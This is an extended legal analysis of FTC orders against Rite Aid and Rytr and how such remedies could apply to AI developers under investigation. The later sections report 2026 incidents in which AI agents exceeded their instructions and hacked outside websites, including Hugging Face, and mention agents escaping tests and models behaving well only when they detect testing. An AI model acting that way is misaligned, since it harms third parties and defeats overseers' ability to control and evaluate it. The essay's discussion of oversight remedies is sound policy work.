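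The tests had to reproduce the conditions in which the system would operate, using consenting participants. A vendor's results on well-lit portraits would not have been enough for a system that used dim store cameras. Testers had to measure how often the system was wrong, using independent evidence such as government identification. They also had to check for statistically significant differences in error rates by race, sex, age and disability.

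Once the system was running, Rite Aid had to use the monthly review to remove any picture that was linked to two or more wrong results, fell below the quality standards, or had been added by employees without a reasonable basis. Managers had to review employees' responses to alerts at least once a year and take any employee who broke the order's rules off the system. The company's board had to receive the assessment and any updates every year.

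The order required Rite Aid to stop using a system if there was no reliable scientific evidence that its results were likely to be accurate. Rite Aid also had to stop if it had reason to believe that wrong results could cause substantial harm, including discrimination, and changes to the program did not "substantially and timely" eliminate the risk.

These terms are much more specific than those of the order that the Eleventh Circuit rejected in *LabMD*. A judge could easily decide whether Rite Aid had reviewed its watchlist in a given month or kept a picture after two confirmed errors. The shutdown duty would be harder to enforce, because the Rite Aid order set no maximum error rate and did not define how much risk could remain. In a close case, experts for the FTC and Rite Aid could have had much the same argument that the court imagined in *LabMD*.

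### Notice, complaints and outside checks

Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal the system to shoppers or the media. Under the order, it would have had to post clear notices and write to each person it enrolled, explaining why they were enrolled, how long it would keep their picture and how to complain. Employees who acted on an alert in a way that could harm someone would also have had to give that person a written notice, beforehand if possible. Rite Aid could have skipped either individual notice for safety reasons or because of the nature of the security incident. If read broadly, that exception could cover many shoplifting cases.

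The notice rules would also have forced Rite Aid to improve its records. In July 2020, most enrollments did not include a name, so the company could not have written to those people. Employees were also supposed to call out the enrolled person's name before asking a shopper to leave, a basic safeguard that was useless when the name was missing. They recorded thousands of cases in which they sent people away based on an enrollment without a name.

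If a shopper complained, Rite Aid had seven days to acknowledge the complaint and another thirty to investigate and explain in writing whether the alert was wrong. It also had to set a deletion date for each type of biometric data and keep the data no longer than reasonably necessary. It could keep data for more than five years only if the law required it or the person had recently consented.

The order required independent assessments of Rite Aid's information security every two years, but it did not require an outside expert to examine the biometric risk program. An assessor could confirm that Rite Aid had protected its watchlist from hackers without checking whether the matching system misidentified people.

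Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify each year that the company had complied with the whole order and had corrected or disclosed any serious breach it knew of. The FTC could also demand records and interview willing employees. These checks gave Rite Aid a reason to be careful, but the chief executive could rely on the company's own experts, and the FTC would have had to know what to look for. Rite Aid had allegedly failed to examine its own system, so the lack of an outside assessment is probably the order's biggest weakness.

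### The end of Rite Aid

Rite Aid said it had stopped using facial recognition more than three years before the settlement, and before the FTC began investigating the technology. The ban therefore only prevented the company from resuming the practice.

Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy a second time in May 2025, with about 1,245 stores left. The last 89 had closed by early October (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*), about nineteen months after the order took effect and more than three years before the facial recognition ban would have ended.

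Rite Aid probably never ran the risk program. It could not lawfully use facial recognition in its stores during those months, and there is no public sign that it used another biometric system covered by the requirement. The order is a useful, detailed model of how to control such a system, but it provides no evidence that the controls work.

CVS now operates 63 former Rite Aid stores, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The order covers Rite Aid's "successors and assigns," but buying stores in a bankruptcy sale does not automatically make CVS a legal successor.

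### The order as a baseline for industry

Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, wanted other companies to follow the order even though it did not bind them. The Record quotes him calling it "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like." He also urged companies to think carefully about how and when they put people into automated systems that could seriously injure them.

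Privacy campaigners welcomed the settlement. Fight for the Future (2023) said the settlement should send a clear message to other companies, and singled out the venue owner Madison Square Garden, whose use of facial recognition it considered possibly even worse than Rite Aid's. Winters (2024), in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, also approved of the order but noted that facial recognition surveillance can be harmful in any context. The risk program does little about this broader concern because its shutdown rule depends on harm from wrong results. A retailer with a very accurate system could still track people through its stores and keep them out for years.

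The opposite objection to the ban is that it also covered accurate systems, but eight years of alleged carelessness help to justify the ban. Rite Aid's alleged breach of the 2010 order also helps to justify it, though less than it might seem, because that order concerned data security.

Bedoya's baseline built on Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya's *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act*, which the Commission had adopted unanimously in May 2023, seven months before the complaint. In it, the Commission warned companies how it would apply its existing powers to biometric technology. Kelley Drye's *FTC Adopts Policy Statement on Biometric Data* lists the practices the statement targeted, including failing to assess foreseeable harms before collecting biometric data, failing to deal promptly with known risks, and collecting the data secretly. The complaint accused Rite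 Aid of much the same conduct.

The statement appears to remain in effect. The FTC's website still listed it in January 2026, although all three of its authors had left the Commission. The FTC has since withdrawn other guidance, including a policy statement on health apps in September (MLex, *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement*, 2026). Even while the statement stands, the current Commission can choose not to bring such cases, because a policy statement only describes how the FTC intends to use its powers.

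The FTC has already rejected part of the thinking behind the Rite Aid order. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* reports that on August 7, 2026, the Commission announced it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims, which allege that a practice harms some groups more than others, even if nobody intended it to. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* rules out discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5, on the ground that Congress wrote a consumer protection law, not a civil rights law. The FTC also agreed to modify compliance duties from three earlier cases involving car dealers, but its announcement does not mention Rite Aid.

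The FTC could still bring most of the Rite Aid case under this policy. When employees search a shopper or throw them out because of a false match, the shopper suffers an injury regardless of race, and the company's failure to test its software or track errors would still be relevant. But the current Commission seems unlikely to require another retailer to measure error rates by race and sex. Without those measurements, a company could report a low average error rate while its system repeatedly misidentified one group of customers.

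## Rytr, OpenAI and Anthropic: how far the approach extends

Rite Aid used facial recognition on its own customers, whereas Rytr only sold a writing tool, and the FTC objected to what Rytr's customers might do with it. A later Commission set aside the Rytr order largely because of that difference. The difference also matters for companies whose general-purpose models have far more uses than Rytr's service.

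### The ban on generating reviews

Rytr sold access to 43 AI writing templates for texts such as emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. In April 2021 it added a template for reviews and testimonials. A user entered a product name or keywords, chose a tone and received up to three drafts. Users could generate unlimited text for $29 a month.

According to an FTC analysis in the Federal Register (2024), Rytr's draft reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them, because the software often invented details. The complaint alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts, which is far more than the number of products any of them could have tried.

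The FTC charged Rytr with giving its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people, and with unfairly offering a service that had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the Commission voted 3–2 to ban it for twenty years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or advertised for that purpose. Rytr had already withdrawn its review template, and it could keep selling its other templates.

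Consumer Reports (2024) supported the order, arguing that the tool would mostly help people write fraudulent reviews and that the injury to shoppers was substantial and foreseeable. An injury need only be likely for a practice to be unfair, but the FTC had the power to demand records from the heaviest users, and its complaint did not identify any posted review.

### The dissents

Two Republican commissioners voted against the case. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), one of them accepted that a company can violate Section 5 by equipping others to deceive. The Supreme Court established this in a 1922 case about a manufacturer that sold falsely labeled "wool" clothing to retailers who knew the truth. Ferguson argued that this theory of liability covers misleading marketing material that a supplier gives to sellers, and products that are deceptive in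 themselves or useful only for breaking the law.

For a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, he would require the FTC to show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it illegally. Otherwise, he wrote, the makers of pencils and word processors would be liable too. He also thought the case threatened free speech and added that "Congress has not given us the power to regulate AI."

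*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) argues that the FTC's unfairness charge treated rough drafts as finished reviews and ignored the drafts' benefits. For example, a draft about dog shampoo that mentions shedding might remind an honest customer that their dog had started shedding more. Holyoak also considered the ban too broad even if Rytr had broken the law.

The dissenters were right about the missing evidence, but 10,000 reviews from one account should make any supplier suspicious. If the FTC had warned Rytr about such accounts and Rytr had kept serving them, the case might have met Ferguson's test. A limit on the number of reviews per account would have stopped the heaviest users without taking the tool away from someone reviewing a hotel.

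### The AI Action Plan and the reversal

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation." It also told the agency to review investigations begun under President Biden, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

On December 22, 2025, Ferguson, by then the chairman, and Mark Meador voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, called this the FTC's first action to implement the plan. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the dissents. The Commission found that the tool had legitimate uses and that the complaint did not show a likely injury or that Rytr knew of any illegal use. It reasoned that an order with no violation behind it protects nobody, so any burden the order places on innovation is undue. The Commission did not estimate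 that burden or name a product the ban had held back.

The FTC Act lets the Commission reopen an order when the public interest requires it. Normally the company first gets thirty days to respond, but Rytr agreed to the change and waived that right. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC had reopened orders on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and nearly always to modify them.

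The Consumer Federation of America criticized the decision in *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025), saying it put technology companies' profits ahead of people. But the FTC continued to act against fake reviews, warning ten companies on the same day that they might be violating its rule on consumer reviews.

### Would the same reasoning undo Rite Aid?

Most of the Rite Aid case would survive the objections to the Rytr case. The complaint described injuries to real shoppers, so the FTC did not have to guess at the harm. Rite Aid also ran the system itself, so the FTC did not need to prove that it knew about someone else's misconduct. Facial recognition has legitimate uses, but the FTC challenged the careless way Rite Aid used it. Everalbum differs even more from Rytr, because the FTC charged the company with breaking its own promises.

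The five-year ban is more open to challenge than the finding of unfairness. Holyoak argued that possible misuse did not justify banning a useful product, and a commissioner who shared her view might have preferred to let Rite Aid resume facial recognition once it had tested the system. Rite Aid has since closed, so the question is hypothetical.

The Rytr decision would give more protection to the vendors that supplied Rite Aid's software, because they sold a tool with lawful uses that another company misused. Under Ferguson's test, the FTC would need evidence that a vendor knew, or had reason to know, how Rite Aid was treating shoppers. But if a vendor had lied about its software's accuracy, the FTC could charge it directly with deception.

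### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On September 30 an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about potential consumer protection violations but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

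The rest comes from press reports. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that it began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) describes the subpoenas, citing an unnamed source. The FTC sent them on October 14. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The source also said the FTC planned to make top executives testify and would later send demands to other AI organizations.

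OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agency appears to have filed no charges against OpenAI or Anthropic by early December.

### Who answers for an agent?

Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson, at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do. He criticized companies for describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability. He also thought it was too early for new laws.

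This position can be consistent with his Rytr dissent, although it sounds like a reversal. OpenAI was running its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so, like Rite Aid, it was using the AI itself. The FTC would therefore not have to show that OpenAI knew what a customer intended.

Liability is less clear when a customer runs the agent. If the customer tells it to commit fraud, the Rytr decision protects a developer that had no reason to know about the fraud. If the customer gives it a harmless task and it hacks a website anyway, there may be no dishonest customer to blame. The FTC could argue that the developer unfairly sold a product with a dangerous defect, especially if earlier incidents had revealed it.

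Section 5 has an advantage over criminal hacking law here because the FTC does not need to prove intent to show unfairness. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony in which the law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that the main federal hacking statute requires intentional access to a computer. A developer whose agent breaks in unexpectedly may not have that intent.

The FTC must prove substantial injury to consumers, which could be difficult when an agent escapes from an internal test. The immediate victim may be a technology company, although the FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers. Its case would be stronger if the agent had exposed users' personal data or disrupted a service they relied on. A general risk of catastrophe from future models would be much harder to establish as substantial injury, particularly for a Commission that rejected the harm in Rytr as speculative.

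### Broken safety promises

Deception would often be easier to prove, because the FTC would not have to show that an unsafe model had injured anyone. Suppose a developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous hacking abilities before release, but then skips the tests. If the claim would matter to a reasonable customer's decision, the case would resemble Everalbum's broken promise to delete photos. The reported demand for marketing materials would help the FTC compare the companies' claims with their conduct.

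*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce such commitments. This is plausible if a company repeats the commitments to customers, but a promise made to the president does not necessarily influence a purchase. A vague promise to follow "best practices" would also be hard to prove false.

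If the FTC relied on deception alone, developers would have a reason to promise less, because a company that makes no safety commitments can't be charged with breaking them. To set a minimum standard for all developers, the FTC would need to use its unfairness authority, or lawmakers would need to pass a new statute.

### The three remedies on a general-purpose model

A use ban would have to name a use or feature. The Rytr order covered services dedicated to reviews or advertised for that purpose, but a general chatbot can write reviews without being either. To stop it from doing so, an order would have to make the developer detect and refuse certain requests, which would also block some honest users. The FTC could more easily ban a particular product, such as agents that make purchases without approval, until the developer fixed a proven fault. It could base that ban on unfairness if the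 product had injured people. A ban on the whole model would stop millions of lawful uses, and a court would probably find it too broad.

Model deletion is a poor remedy for safety incidents, because an agent can escape from a test even if its developer obtained all the training data lawfully. The FTC would have to rely on unfairness and argue that the model itself was too dangerous to keep. If a developer had lied to users about training on their conversations, the FTC could seek deletion on the basis of deception, but the objections to destroying a whole model over a small share of its data would be just as strong.

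A risk program is the most practical of the three remedies. The FTC could require one under its unfairness authority if a developer's careless testing had injured consumers. It could also use its deception authority to require a program tied to the false claim, such as outside checks on a company that had lied about its safety tests.

Rite Aid's program would need substantial changes to cover general-purpose models. A face match is either right or wrong, but a general-purpose model has no single error rate, so the order would need separate tests for hazards such as hacking and fraud. Annual tests would be too infrequent for a company that releases several models a year, so the order should require testing before each release and after any major change.

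The terms would also have to be precise to satisfy *LabMD*. An order could bar test agents from using the internet without a named manager's written approval. It could also require the developer to keep complete logs, have a working shutdown procedure, and report any unauthorized access within 24 hours. It should also require an outside evaluator, which Rite Aid's program lacked.

### Similar terms from the states

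State attorneys general can impose such terms under their own consumer protection laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that its lending model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest had also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and had not adequately tested its models for discrimination.

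The settlement required Earnest to adopt written policies for its models, test them for unfair results and report to the attorney general. These requirements resemble the Rite Aid risk program, but Earnest was still making loans, so its program could show whether such controls work in practice. The case also relied partly on disparate impact, a theory the FTC abandoned in August 2026.

States have since turned to the largest developers. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. California sued in November over the Hugging Face attack, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If OpenAI fights that case to judgment, a court may have to decide what precautions a frontier developer owes the public, a question no FTC settlement has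 resolved.

### Can existing regulators oversee AI?

The main argument for relying on existing regulators is that they can act now. The FTC opened its investigation without waiting for Congress to define a frontier model or create an agency. It can also fit an order to what went wrong, as when it required Rite Aid to fix its bad photos and poor training. Those terms would make no sense for a chatbot.

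Still, this approach is fast only compared with legislation. Rytr offered its review template for more than three years before the FTC acted, and Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition over three years before it settled. Such a delay is tolerable for fake reviews, but it could be disastrous if a model can cause widespread damage within days. The FTC can investigate before a release and seek an injunction if it has evidence of a violation, but Section 5 does not require developers to get the FTC's approval first.

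Because an order binds only one company, OpenAI could accept strict limits on testing agents while its competitors continued without them. Settlements can also influence other companies informally, which Holyoak considered dangerous because a settlement can change an industry's behavior even when its legal theory would fail in court.

The FTC also has to judge technical evidence that the developers mostly control. It can demand documents and hire experts, but it would need people who could tell whether a test was realistic and whether a model had behaved well only because it detected the test. An outside evaluator could help, as long as the developer did not choose it or control what it could publish.

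The FTC's priorities can also change quickly. The Rytr order was supposed to last twenty years, but the Commission set it aside after about one. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, although the FTC Act allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In September 2025, in an early order in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let Slaughter's removal take effect while it considered the case. When the Commission set aside the Rytr order three months later, nobody who had voted for it was still a commissioner. Ferguson now also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report and fix safety incidents immediately. His closeness to the White House may help him act faster, but it gives companies and the public less reason to expect the policy to outlast the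 president.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy that shows how differently a new Commission can use the same law. Under the proposal, developers deceive users if they secretly steer a model's answers away from what users expect, even to comply with state law, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026). A developer that adjusted its chatbot to meet a state's discrimination rules might therefore have to tell users or risk an FTC case. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government should not decide what is true.

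A court injunction would be harder to reverse than the Rytr order, because a judge would have to approve the change. But the AI Action Plan calls for the FTC to review its injunctions too. If the agency and the company both want one lifted, the judge may hear no argument for keeping it.
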